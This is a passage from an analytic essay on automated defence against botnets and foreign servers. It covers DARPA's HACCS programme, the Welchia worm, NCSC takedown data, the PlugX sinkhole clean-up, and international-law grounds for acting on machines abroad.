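Four years before SMOKE, DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) called for autonomous software agents that would defend against botnets by entering infected networks through known security holes and disabling the botnet software. Most infected devices were in neutral networks, so protecting the military's own networks would not be enough, and existing cleanup methods took too much time and staff. To operate at the necessary scale, the agents had to work even when the owners did not know about the infection and did not help remove it.

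DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

1. Find the infected networks by their traffic, and work out from a distance which devices each contains and which versions of software they run.
2. Produce exploits, pieces of code that use a known vulnerability to get in, without disturbing the device's normal work. They had to be safe even if the first step had identified the device wrongly.
3. Build agents that move from device to device through a partly or wholly unknown network until they reach the infected one, or a place from which they can cut off its control traffic, and that shut themselves down afterwards.
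4. Combine the parts, add the actual method of disabling the malware, and test the whole system.

The teams were to work in parallel through three phases of 16 months each, with rising targets.

| Area | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 5% of the world's internet addresses, with 80% accuracy | 25%, with 90% accuracy | 80%, with 95% accuracy |
| Enter | 10 exploits | 100 exploits | 1,000 exploits |
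| Neutralise | 10 simulated networks; 30% of the agent's code verified | 1,000 networks; 75% verified; rules of operation formally specified | 10,000 networks; 95% verified; rules formally verified |
| Combine | Evaluate the other teams' work from the attacker's side | Build the common framework | Demonstrate the system in a military exercise |

The accuracy targets cover both detecting botnets and identifying devices. Many devices can share one public internet address. They may all belong to one household or, with some providers, to many separate customers, so an outsider who scans the address sees a mixture. DARPA told applicants to deal with this, but it set a single percentage and didn't say how the errors might divide between infected networks that the software misses and clean ones that it wrongly flags as infected.

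That division matters because even an accurate system can flag more clean networks than infected ones. Suppose the final system were right about 95 percent of infected networks and 95 percent of clean ones, and one network in 100 were infected. Among 100,000 networks, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 4,950, so only about one flagged network in six would have a botnet. DARPA did foresee that agents would sometimes enter clean networks, since it asked for agents that shut themselves down when they find no botnet, but by then the agent has already broken in.

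The rules of operation were meant to limit where agents could go and when they had to stop. In its announcement, DARPA allows for rules that put certain types of networks or devices out of bounds and asks the first group of teams to supply the information needed to follow them. A participant at the 2017 briefing was told that critical infrastructure such as the power grid was within the programme's scope. DARPA wanted the software to recognise such networks, and the rules would determine whether and how it should act there. According to the answers recorded by Keromytis, any stay on a device should also be short, and legal authority lay outside the technical programme.

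Formal verification, the programme's main safeguard, means proving mathematically that software obeys its specification. A proof can show that an agent never acts on a device labelled as hospital equipment, but not that devices are labelled correctly. If the first step mistakes an infusion pump for a home router, even a verified agent will enter the pump.

DARPA received 30 offers, according to ExecutiveBiz, which reports contracts of $8.7 million for Systems Technology and Research and $7.5 million for Arizona State University. Sotera Defense Solutions, Aarno Labs and Kudu Dynamics each received between $6.5 million and $7.9 million, according to *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* (2018) in Military & Aerospace Electronics. Packet Forensics started with $1.2 million and then received two additions of $10 million each, according to the same magazine's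 *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives the programme about $57 million over fiscal years 2018 to 2020. In it, DARPA plans to test the agents in synthetic and contained environments and intends the results for US agencies with the legal authority to use them. According to Munoz's *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations*, DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, later told reporters that the programme was making strides. DARPA's page on HACCS now lists it as complete but gives no results. The percentages in the announcement are goals, so they aren't evidence of what such agents can do.

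### What a 1 percent error would mean

Suppose a successor to HACCS did much better than the HACCS targets and misidentified only 1 percent of the devices it entered. In an operation against 100,000 devices, it would misidentify 1,000. If one in 200 of those were in a hospital or a factory, the operation would enter five such machines by mistake, on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of entering none would be below 1 percent. An approver who signs for 100,000 devices at this error rate should therefore expect the operation to reach a hospital or a factory. At 5 percent, the error rate that the last HACCS target would suggest, the operation would misidentify 5,000 devices, including an average of 25 in hospitals or factories.

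A response that hit five wrong devices would not necessarily break all five, because an exploit written for one product will often fail on another. HACCS called for exploits that do no harm when this happens. If each wrong device had a one in ten chance of crashing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one crash in a hospital or a factory would be roughly 40 percent. The effect of such a crash might be trivial, or it might stop a ventilator.

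The figure of five may also be too low. Old and unusual equipment is harder to identify from outside than a common laptop, and hospitals and factories have a lot of it, so their share of the errors could well exceed one in 200. The errors may also not be independent. If the software confuses one model of infusion pump with one model of router, it will do so everywhere, and the operation may reach no pumps or several hundred on the same afternoon. The average does not show this risk, so an approver should also ask for the worst plausible case.

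### The worm that installed patches

The calculation also leaves out the damage a response can do even when it reaches the right machines, which accounted for most of the damage in the best-known attempt to repair other people's computers without permission. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch the month before. A week later a second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded the patch from Microsoft and looked for more machines to enter. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when too many computers on one network did this at once, the traffic brought the network down.

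Welchia, a worm meant to remove Blaster, did more harm than Blaster to both the US Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs. It nearly halted web services on 50,000 Navy computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Blaster had not troubled the Navy because its antivirus software recognised that worm. Navy staff planned to install the patch that same week, but were testing it first because earlier patches had caused problems. The Department of Veterans Affairs also coped with Blaster, but its network could not handle Welchia, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003).

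Welchia also reached machines that its author may not have considered. It infected cash machines at two financial institutions, which then began scanning for other vulnerable machines. *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (Poulsen, 2003) calls this the first confirmed case of malicious code in cash machines. They ran a version of Windows with the same flaw, which the worm could detect, but it had no information about what the machines were for. On 23 September, the system that the State Department used to check visa applicants stopped for nine hours, and no American consulate could issue a visa. Officials did not name the cause, but according to *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 2003), a message to embassies said that Welchia had been found at one facility.

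Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought that the Navy's experience should end support for defensive worms. That conclusion is too broad if it covers every action on other people's machines, because the Coreflood takedown stopped malware on a similar scale with little harm. Welchia's unknown author had no testing programme, no list of excluded networks and no way to recall the worm. Keromytis's briefing cites Welchia among earlier efforts that were feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe, and HACCS was an attempt to supply what those efforts lacked.

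It is less clear that HACCS would have caught Welchia's particular fault. Each copy of the worm worked roughly as designed, and the trouble came from thousands of copies running together. Tests on 10,000 simulated networks would show this only if the simulations included the load on shared links, and a proof that one agent follows its rules wouldn't show it.

An approver can limit such surprises by permitting a response in stages, with perhaps 200 devices on the first day and a pause before the next 2,000. The approval can also set a maximum number of devices, name the excluded types and require the software to stop when devices fail to come back online. The pause is useful only if the defender can find out about failures. A hospital that doesn't know anyone has accessed its equipment will report a crash to the manufacturer, so the defender must either monitor the devices afterwards or tell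 someone on the other side what it did.

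## Choosing between direct action and a request to CERTs, hosting firms or carriers

There is much less uncertainty about an outside machine when the person who runs it decides what to do with it. A dental practice, for example, knows whether its office computer also stores patients' X-rays, and its internet provider can at least call and ask. On the indirect route, the defender gives the evidence to the operator or provider and leaves the action to them. This takes time and sometimes fails, so a defender considering direct action needs to know how long such requests take and how often they fail.

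### How a request travels

The defender first prepares a request that gives the address the traffic came from, the exact time, the log entries that show the attack, and the action the defender wants taken. Where customers share an address, a detailed timestamp lets the operator find the infected machine in its own logs, according to Senki's *PlugX Infections*, a guide for network operators.

Next the defender looks up who has authority over the machine. Public registers usually show which company holds an address or sold a domain name. A hosting firm can switch off a server it rents out. A registrar, which sells domain names, can stop a name from working, but the server behind it stays up. A carrier can drop traffic to or from an address, but only on its own network. A national CERT often controls none of these, but it knows whom to call in its own country and can vouch for the complaint.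 Whoever receives the request checks the evidence and decides whether to act. The defender then watches the machine and, if nothing changes, writes again or tries somebody else.

Software can do nearly all of the sender's work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run a Takedown Service since 2017 that finds malicious sites and notifies the host or owner. Its Early Warning service checks millions of events a day against the addresses that British organisations have registered, and sends each organisation a daily notice of anything relevant. *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* reports that the service warned 570 organisations about active malware on their networks in 2022. It is harder to automate the recipient's job of deciding whether a stranger's complaint is true.

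A request changes nothing on anyone's machine, so it is not an external response and software can send it without approval. But some recipients also act automatically. Computer Weekly reports that under a British scheme called Share and Defend, the NCSC passes lists of malicious domains to internet providers, whose filters block them for customers in close to real time. That does little harm to outside machines, since each provider filters only its own customers' connections. If a hosting firm instead automatically suspended every server named in a notice, the defender's software would in effect be switching off strangers' servers without human approval at either end. A drafter can close this gap by counting a suspension as the defender's own external response whenever the host has agreed to act on the defender's notices without reviewing them.

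### How long hosts take

Britain has published unusually detailed figures. The table gives some from the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* for attacks hosted in the United Kingdom in 2021. The median is the time by which half of the campaigns were offline.

| What the service had removed | Campaigns | Median time online |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money | 19,939 | 10 hours |
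| Web shells | 4,649 | 47 hours |
| Command-and-control servers, recorded as control centres | 18 | 72 hours |
| Command-and-control servers, recorded by numerical address | 53 | 223 hours |
| Fake shops | 1,737 | 1,113 hours |

The differences probably depend largely on how easily a host can check the complaint. A page imitating the tax office is obviously fraudulent, but a command-and-control server looks much like any other server, and a fake shop may look real until the goods fail to arrive.

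Some removals also took much longer than the median. Of the phishing campaigns in the table, 35 percent were down within four hours and 65 percent within a day, but a quarter lasted more than 49 hours, and the mean was 116.5 hours. The figures cover only attacks that the service succeeded in having removed, so they may make the method look more effective than it is.

Phishing takedowns have since become much faster. In October 2025 the British security minister said in *Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks* (Jarvis, 2025) that over 1.2 million phishing campaigns had been removed, half of them within an hour of detection. These figures do not show how quickly command-and-control servers, which matter more here, are removed. The best evidence on those is still the 2021 data, in which the median takedown time for servers in Britain was between three and nine days.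 The service was faster with 26 control centres that used British government themes, removing them in a median of four hours, wherever they were hosted. All of these command-and-control samples are small.

Three days is far too slow to stop an intrusion in progress, but the power company can do that itself by blocking the address at its own gateway within seconds. It can then use the request to deal with the machine. The delay matters when the machine keeps harming people who haven't blocked it.

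The FBI deleted web shells from American mail servers in 2021, and the same wave of attacks reached Britain, which allows a rough comparison between direct action and warning the owners. The British service found 2,920 infected mail servers in the UK between March and December, tried to reach the owners at likely email addresses such as "postmaster" and "admin", and monitored the servers for removal. The median removal time of 47 hours for web shells of all kinds suggests that many owners respond to a warning alone. A stronger measure makes sense for those who don't, like the owners in the FBI's case.

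### PlugX: a botnet for seven dollars

PlugX is a program for controlling Windows computers remotely, and espionage groups linked to China have used it since at least 2008. In 2020 one of them, known as Mustang Panda, modified its version to copy itself onto flash drives so that it could reach computers with no internet connection. The copies spread around the world, and each was programmed to contact the same IP address for commands.

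By September 2023 nobody was answering at that address, and researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired it for $7. Aimé and Meslay report in *Unplugging PlugX* that a simple server they put there received about a thousand requests a second. Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries. The number of infected computers was probably far lower, because many internet connections change address from time to time. On any one day, the server received requests from 90,000 to 100,000 addresses.

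Sekoia had built a sinkhole, and it turned out that the sinkhole could also give orders. PlugX encrypts its messages, but half of the key is in the malware and the server supplies the other half. The malware never checks who is answering. Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways of using this to remove it:

- The server sends the malware's own self-delete command. One short reply is enough, and the same reply works on every infected computer. Any infected flash drive stays infected.
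- The server sends a small program, using six replies, and has the malware run it. The program cleans the computer and any infected flash drive plugged in at that moment. It deletes the malware and the files that the malware had collected on the drive, and moves the user's own files back from the hidden folder where the malware had put them.

The researchers call the second method very intrusive because it rearranges the contents of someone else's flash drive. It also misses any drive that isn't plugged in at the time.

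Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every computer that called in, anywhere in the world. It worried about the legal consequences of altering computers in countries where it had no authority, so it left the choice to each country's CERT, police or cybersecurity agency. The company called this "sovereign disinfection".

A computer's address can point to the wrong government, because a computer in one country can reach the internet through another, for example over a satellite link. Sekoia therefore asked each authority for a list of the networks, each under a single operator's control, that it wanted cleaned. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, an authority that supplied a list would get access for three months, during which the sinkhole would answer any PlugX request from a listed network with a command to remove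 the malware.

Sekoia built a web portal for this in a week. Officials used it to view the infections in their country and select networks or ranges of addresses. When an infected computer in the selection connected, the sinkhole sent the order and logged it. Officials chose the targets and software handled each machine, as in the middle version of the approval rule.

The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and assigned it to the gendarmerie's cybercrime unit, and Europol, the EU's police agency, presented the method to partner countries. The clean-up began on 18 July 2024, about ten months after Sekoia acquired the address. Thirty-four countries asked for the sinkhole's logs, 22 expressed interest in removal, and ten went ahead with it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The campaign relied mainly on the self-delete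 command. The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal orders to 5,539 addresses.

That is about 6 percent of the addresses that connected on a typical day. Sekoia, quoted by The Hacker News (2024), was not surprised, because the countries that asked for removal were not the most infected ones and some had listed only particular networks or addresses. About 15 countries had over 80 percent of the infections, led by Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States. Each participating country also needed a legal basis for altering its residents' computers, and the drop from 22 interested countries to ten suggests that this was hard to arrange. The technique also couldn't reach computers that were not connected to the internet.

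There were almost 11 orders per address on average. Several infected computers may have shared an address, or the same computer may have caught the worm again from a flash drive, so the total doesn't show how many computers stayed clean.

Respect for borders left more than nine-tenths of the botnet in place, but the loss was smaller than it sounds. Once Sekoia held the address, the infected computers were contacting a server that gave them no harmful orders, so the attackers were not spying through it during the ten months of negotiation. The remaining danger was that somebody else might take over the address, or divert the traffic to it, and so gain control of the botnet. Aimé and Meslay, who had just shown that this could be done for $7, stress this danger. Still, holding the address gave Sekoia time to ask for permission, and a defender in that position has a weak case for cleaning foreign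 computers without it.

### The FBI's nine warrants

The United States also worked with the French, through its own courts. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant*, sworn by an FBI agent in December 2024, sets out the procedure. A search warrant from an American federal court normally covers property in that court's own district, but a botnet's computers can be spread across many districts. Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the federal criminal procedure rules, if somebody has illegally damaged computers in five or more districts, one magistrate judge can authorise a remote search of all of them.

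A French police agency had access to the server in France that the infected computers were still contacting, so the FBI did not have to break into the computers. When a computer made contact, the server used a function of the malware to get the computer's internet address. If the address was American, the server sent the self-delete command, which removed the malware's files and the settings that restarted it. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or transmit their contents. The warrant allowed nothing else, so the agents could not read documents or repair other faults.

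Each warrant allowed the server to repeat the procedure at any hour for 14 days. The judge issued the first of nine on 28 August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. Under this standing approval, no one reviewed individual computers, but the FBI had to tell a court how the operation was going at every renewal. By the time the last warrant expired, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though the number of infected computers was presumably smaller because addresses change.

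One weakness of the procedure is how it locates computers. The agent told the court that the command would affect only computers in the United States, but acknowledged in a footnote that an IP address shows a computer's location only "within limits". The command could therefore have reached a traveller in Canada who connected through an American company's network. The harm would have been slight, but Sekoia's lists of networks were meant to reduce this kind of error.

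The other weak point is delayed notice. The FBI asked to wait until 11 January 2025 to tell the owners, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware. It then planned to notify them through their internet providers and to post public announcements. An owner could therefore have gone up to four and a half months without learning that a computer had held espionage software or that the traces of it were gone. The delay matters most to organisations, because deleting PlugX may not shut the intruders out. Senki advises anyone who finds it to assume that the intruders have other ways into the network and to investigate thoroughly, which an owner can't do without knowing about the infection.

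### What states have promised one another

In 2015 UN member states accepted 11 voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, as interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* explains. Two of them bear directly on requests for others to act, and the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) restates both with guidance on how to apply them.

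Under the norm on assistance, a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. It should also respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity from its own territory aimed at another state's critical infrastructure, with due regard for sovereignty. The norm would cover the power company in the earlier example, whose government could ask the dentist's government to act, but it would not cover a bakery. It would also have been of little use against PlugX, because many of the infected computers were in private homes. Even when the norm applies, the state receiving a request judges whether it is appropriate.

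Under the norm on CERTs, states should not harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious international activity. These duties support each other, because a state has little reason to spare a foreign CERT that takes part in attacks.

A government making a request also needs to know whom to contact. UN expert groups recommended a directory of national contacts in 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), and states agreed in 2022 to set one up. When it opened in May 2024, 92 states had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). By October 2025, more than 120 had done so. The directory lists technical and diplomatic contacts, so a government can reach the people who handle incidents and, if they don't help, the foreign ministry.

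UN officials test the directory with "pings", messages that measure how quickly a contact replies. A ping reveals when an official has changed jobs, a common problem with such lists, but a quick reply is weak evidence that the same person could get a server switched off at a weekend. Staffing is a further difficulty for small states. In a 2026 United Nations transcript, Vanuatu's delegate supports the directory but notes that the same few officials often have to operate every channel, and argues that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". Automation could make the staffing problem worse, because a defender's software can write ten thousand requests overnight and an office of four people can't read them. Software that sends requests should therefore group them by campaign and put the most urgent first.

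### Slow hosts, hostile governments and lost trust

Some hosts are slow, as critics complain. Among the ten companies that hosted the most phishing with British government themes in 2021, MultiDC had a median of 417 hours and Google 493. Google does not set out to shelter criminals, so a slow response need not mean bad faith. Hosts can also improve. Namecheap, which hosted nearly 70 percent of these campaigns in January 2021, had a median of 66 hours. The NCSC showed the company its figures, Namecheap provided a route for urgent complaints while it changed how it handled abuse, and by April the median was under two hours. Phishing groups then began to move elsewhere. This strongly supports contacting large hosts directly, but it also means that the worst attackers will collect at whichever hosts are slowest.

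Some hosts deliberately ignore complaints and advertise that they do. The defender can then go to the carriers that connect the host to the rest of the internet, to the registrar if the attack depends on a domain name, or to domestic internet providers, who can block the address for their own customers. Share and Defend takes the last approach, which needs no cooperation from abroad. It protects British users, but the server can still attack everyone else.

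A hostile government may refuse a request or pass it to the attackers, who then learn what the defender has noticed. The FBI's reason for delaying notice applies here too. But the defender often does not need that government's cooperation. American prosecutors say that the Chinese government paid for the PlugX worm, yet Sekoia and the French police took control of it without Beijing's help, because the address was for sale and the infected computers were spread around the world. Attackers who hide their traffic by routing it through other countries put part of their operation within reach of governments that may be willing to help. Requests fail when the machine that matters is in the hostile state or its host is under that state's protection.

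The objection about trust is that CERTs would share less if they suspected that their answers reached an agency planning to break into machines. To get the dentist's computer cleaned, a CERT may have to tell its foreign counterpart what the machine is, what software it runs and how the intruder got in, and such an agency would want the same information. If CERTs shared less, every defender would lose the quickest way of contacting the owner of a machine they don't know. Removing malware is arguably not "malicious", so the UN norm may not forbid a CERT to do it, but a foreign government can't easily tell an intrusion meant to remove malware from a hostile one while it is happening.

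The NCSC's experience suggests the objection is less severe than that. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, yet hosts act on its notices. However, a private contractor, Netcraft, sends these notices, and they are mostly about fraud, which nearly every host and government wants stopped. Requests about espionage would test hosts' trust much more. The safest arrangement is for the CERT to send and answer requests while the police or another agency carries out any external response, under a warrant or a statute such as Japan's new law. France and the United States both did this with PlugX, where the police ran the operation under the supervision of a prosecutor or a court.

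### When a request is enough

A defender can settle most cases by working through the following steps. Software can carry out the first three.

1. Block the attack at home, and ask domestic carriers to block it too. If this stops the harm to everyone the defender is responsible for, there is time to ask.
2. Send the evidence to whoever is closest to the machine: the owner if known, otherwise the host or provider, with a copy to the CERT in that country. Leave out anyone who is likely to warn the attacker.
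3. Set a deadline and escalate when it passes. On the British figures for phishing, most hosts that act promptly have done so within a day, and after two days it makes more sense to try the carrier or registrar than to keep waiting. For command-and-control servers a longer deadline is realistic, unless people are being hurt in the meantime.
4. If the host and carriers do nothing, go to the government through the CERT or the UN directory. Start here if the remedy involves altering many people's computers, because a hosting firm can't consent to that for them. Offer the government the means to do it, as Sekoia did, and accept that some will decline.
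5. Consider direct action abroad only if serious harm is continuing, blocking can't contain it, and everyone with authority over the machine has refused, failed to answer in time, or can't safely be asked. The action must also be likely to work. If the attacker can rent another server by the evening, disabling this one gains a few hours at most.

The dentist's computer would almost never get past the second or third step, and neither would an ordinary phishing site. A botnet whose command address the defender already holds belongs at the fourth, since the sinkhole keeps the infected machines from receiving new orders while governments decide. The cases that reach the fifth are more like a server whose operators are using it to shut down hospitals in several other countries, while the country where it is located shelters them. No host or carrier will disconnect the server in time, and the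 hospitals can't all block it, so the defending state has to ask whether international law allows it to act on the server itself.

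## Checking the legal grounds for acting on a machine abroad

A state that wants to disable the server attacking the hospitals must first know whether entering it would break international law. If it would, the state needs a legal ground that excuses the breach. No treaty deals specifically with what states may do to one another's computers, so lawyers work from general rules and from governments' statements about how they interpret those rules.

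### Whether entering a foreign machine is a breach in itself

Every state has authority over the computers on its territory, but governments disagree about whether another state breaks the law merely by entering one without permission. In 2018 the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law contains no rule against this. On his view, an intrusion is unlawful only if it amounts to force or to prohibited intervention, meaning coercion of a state in matters it may decide for itself, such as its elections. France took nearly the opposite position in 2019, saying that a state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out any cyberattack on French digital systems or produces any effects on French territory by digital means. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, quotes both positions and agrees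 with France that the rule exists, but calls the French version extremely broad.

Suppose an agency sends the PlugX self-delete command to a computer in a country that never asked for it. The malware disappears and the computer works as before. This is probably lawful on the British view, since the command coerces nobody and does no damage, but it is a breach of international law on the French view.

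Corn and Taylor (2017), in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, make a serious argument that supports the British view. They point out that most cyber operations fall short of force and don't fit the traditional elements of intervention, and they reject the idea that sovereignty supplies a separate rule for the rest. But few governments have followed Britain. According to Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a growing number, including Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. The United States has moved away from a 2017 memorandum in which its Defense Department rejected such a rule.

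Governments that accept the rule still disagree about what breaches it. New Zealand does not regard every unauthorised intrusion as a breach. Most governments agree that physical damage is one, and Schmitt thinks the prevailing view also covers a permanent loss of function. A police operation may be a breach even if it damages nothing, because the right to enforce the law in a territory belongs to its government.

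Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) found it unclear whether any unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty or only one above some threshold, and newer statements have not settled the question. The 55-member African Union adopted a common position in 2024 under which spying through a computer violates the target state's sovereignty even without harmful effects. The European Union adopted a declaration in November 2024, and ComplexDiscovery reports that 17 NATO allies had individual positions by early 2026, while five had published nothing. Thailand and South Korea were among the states that added their positions before the last session of a UN working group in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

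A drafter can't know which view the host state will take afterwards, so it is safer to assume the strict one. This adds little burden when a person has to examine each external response anyway. Blocking traffic at home needs no justification under either view. International law usually doesn't prevent a response against a private machine at home either, so the case for human approval there depends on domestic law and the risk to the owner.

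### Four grounds and one ransomware server

The table lists four grounds that can make an otherwise unlawful entry lawful. It follows Schmitt and Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*. Both start from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

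| Ground | When it applies | Must a state be behind the attack? | Limits on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host state's government agrees | No | The terms of the agreement |
| Countermeasure | A state has broken an obligation that it owes to the victim state | Yes | Aims only to stop the wrong or obtain reparation; no force; proportionate to the injury; reversible as far as possible; normally follows a demand to stop, notice and an offer to negotiate |
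| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest, and nothing else can protect it | No | Must not seriously impair another state's essential interests; closed to a state that contributed to the situation |
| Self-defence | An armed attack occurs; some states add an imminent one | Disputed | Only when milder means won't work, and only as much force as ending the attack requires |

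Suppose criminals rent a server in a neutral country and use it to attack hospitals elsewhere with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. The criminals work for no government. The hospitals' state wants to break into the server and disable it.

Consent is the safest ground, but it has to come from the neutral government. The hosting firm's permission to log in doesn't authorise foreign police work on its country's territory. A government willing to consent may prefer to seize the server itself, which would make the intrusion unnecessary.

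The first condition for countermeasures is a wrongful act by a state. It isn't met here, because no state is responsible for what criminals do when they act for themselves. A state would be responsible if they were following its instructions or working under its direction or control.

Schmitt notes that a countermeasure against a non-state group might also be available if the state it operates from is neglecting its duty of due diligence, roughly a duty to take reasonable steps against harmful operations from its territory once it knows of them. The countermeasure would then respond to that state's own wrongful failure to act. It is less clear how firm this duty is. The African Union's common position, quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law*, refers to an obligation to combat malicious and criminal cyber operations by non-state actors, but the 2015 UN norm about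 curbing such activity is voluntary.

Because of this duty, a request for help can serve as evidence that the other government knew about the server. If it received the server's address and the logs and did nothing for a week, it can hardly claim ignorance. An automatic notice to an abuse mailbox that nobody reads is much weaker evidence. A government that tried to help but failed for lack of skilled staff is also in a better position than one that shelters the criminals, because the duty only requires reasonable steps. Even against a state that has done nothing, the hospitals' state should prefer locking the criminals out of the server to wiping the disk, because it can reverse a lockout.

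Necessity fits the hospitals' case better, because it doesn't depend on who the attackers are or on whether the neutral state has done anything wrong. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations, counts an attack on critical infrastructure with severe effects on public health as a clear case for it, according to Stroppa. The difficult condition to meet is that nothing else will work. The plea fails if the hospitals can cut the connection and restore their files from backups, or if disabling the server would achieve nothing. Switching off the server doesn't decrypt files that are already locked, and it might destroy the only copy of the keys. The plea is strongest while the server is still directing attacks on other hospitals that can't block it. The approver also needs to know what else the server does, because a clinic in the neutral country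 may be renting space on the same machine.

The ransomware probably doesn't trigger the right of self-defence, which would justify far more than disabling a server. To decide whether a cyber operation is an armed attack, most governments that have addressed the question compare its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. France would include considerable economic damage, and the United States thinks any illegal use of force may be enough. Many deaths across several hospitals might qualify, but a week of cancelled surgery probably would not. When Stroppa wrote, no state had officially called a cyber operation an armed attack.

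Self-defence is also harder to justify because the attackers are private. The International Court of Justice has tied self-defence to attacks by or on behalf of a state, but Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States accept it against independent groups. Many who accept it still require that the host state be unable or unwilling to stop the attack, so the hospitals' state would again have to find out whether the neutral government can and will do so.

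Software that responded to the ransomware within seconds would not have time to find out whether the neutral state would act. Its response would therefore have to be justified by necessity, unless the two governments had agreed to such responses beforehand.

### What autonomy changes

Schmitt thinks autonomy raises problems of fact but hardly any new problems of law. A state is responsible for its software as it is for its other tools, so if a military unit launches a program, the program's effects count as the state's conduct even if nobody in the unit foresaw them. A breach of sovereignty doesn't require intent, and Haataja adds that an unlawful use of force doesn't either. Prohibited intervention does require intent, because a state can't coerce another by accident.

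If a program responds to an attack by one state and the damage spreads to computers in another, Schmitt would hold the program's owner responsible to the second state, even if the owner reasonably believed that nothing would spread. The International Law Commission also thinks that states take countermeasures at their own risk. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed, though a minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Schmitt objects that this excuse would leave the innocent state to bear the loss without any right to reparation. His objection is stronger when the acting state has chosen to exercise less control.

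Haataja agrees that the legal questions are old ones, but argues that mistakes about them are more likely in automatic defence than in planned offence. His example of planned offence is Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It had to find its target and act without instructions, because the plant's computers were not connected to the internet. Its developers knew what equipment the plant used, and the copies that spread to other countries did no damage there. The developers of an automatic hack-back, by contrast, do not know its target until the attack arrives.

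Haataja imagines a defensive program called Chaos that protects one state's networks and responds when another state attacks them. If Chaos only traces the source of the attack, few states would call that a breach. If it disrupts the attacker's machines, it probably violates sovereignty, and causing significant physical damage would probably be a use of force. To justify force as self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that the other state was responsible, that the attack was grave enough, and that blocking and diplomacy would not be enough. Haataja then supposes that Chaos finds dormant malware that could open the floodgates of a dam. Striking first would be very hard to justify, because Chaos could delete the malware from its own state's networks.

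The amount of preparation matters more than whether a tool is offensive or defensive. A defensive command that has been tested and removes one known strain of malware has well-understood effects. Haataja acknowledges that an offensive program can surprise its makers if it receives only a goal and works out its own method. His argument is therefore strongest against defences that choose both the target and the method during the attack.

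### Notice, proportionality and the responsible state

Software can send a demand to stop and a notice of countermeasures, but an offer to negotiate means little if the response follows a second later. The law makes an exception for urgent cases. France and the Netherlands object to giving notice that would let the target prepare, and Britain objects to giving notice that would reveal secret capabilities. Stroppa reads the exception more narrowly, so that urgency excuses the notice but not the demand to stop, and somebody has to judge whether a given case is urgent. A government facing a long campaign could arguably make the demand once, before it switches the software on.

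Proportionality is harder to automate, because it depends on the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake as well as the amount of damage. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) offers the best reply, arguing that the law has never required precision. In 1978, an arbitral tribunal considered a dispute in which France had refused to let an American airline change to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States had threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal held that the American threat was not "clearly disproportionate" and that such judgments can only be approximate.

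Margulies would give similar latitude to a state that takes every feasible precaution with its software. The state should study the adversary's network in advance, use a second system to monitor the software, help repair unintended damage and review the results. It can also test beforehand whether its passive defences would stop a particular attack, so that the software doesn't have to determine this during an emergency such as a power grid failure.

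This deals well with the size of a response. If a program can only interrupt one server for ten minutes and can't delete anything, the interruption will be proportionate to most serious attacks, provided the server runs nothing vital. But Margulies concedes that a substantive duty of precaution outside armed conflict is still emerging, so other states need not accept the leeway that goes with it.

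Programmed limits also can't make a countermeasure lawful against a state that did nothing wrong. People could attribute a campaign in advance and let software respond to its later attacks, but the software would have to recognise the campaign, and attackers forge one another's technical traces, as Olympic Destroyer showed. Margulies himself describes a medical program that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients had done well in the past. They had done well because doctors always sent them straight to intensive care. A defensive program trained on past accusations could likewise learn to blame states that have often been accused, and he gives Iran as an example.

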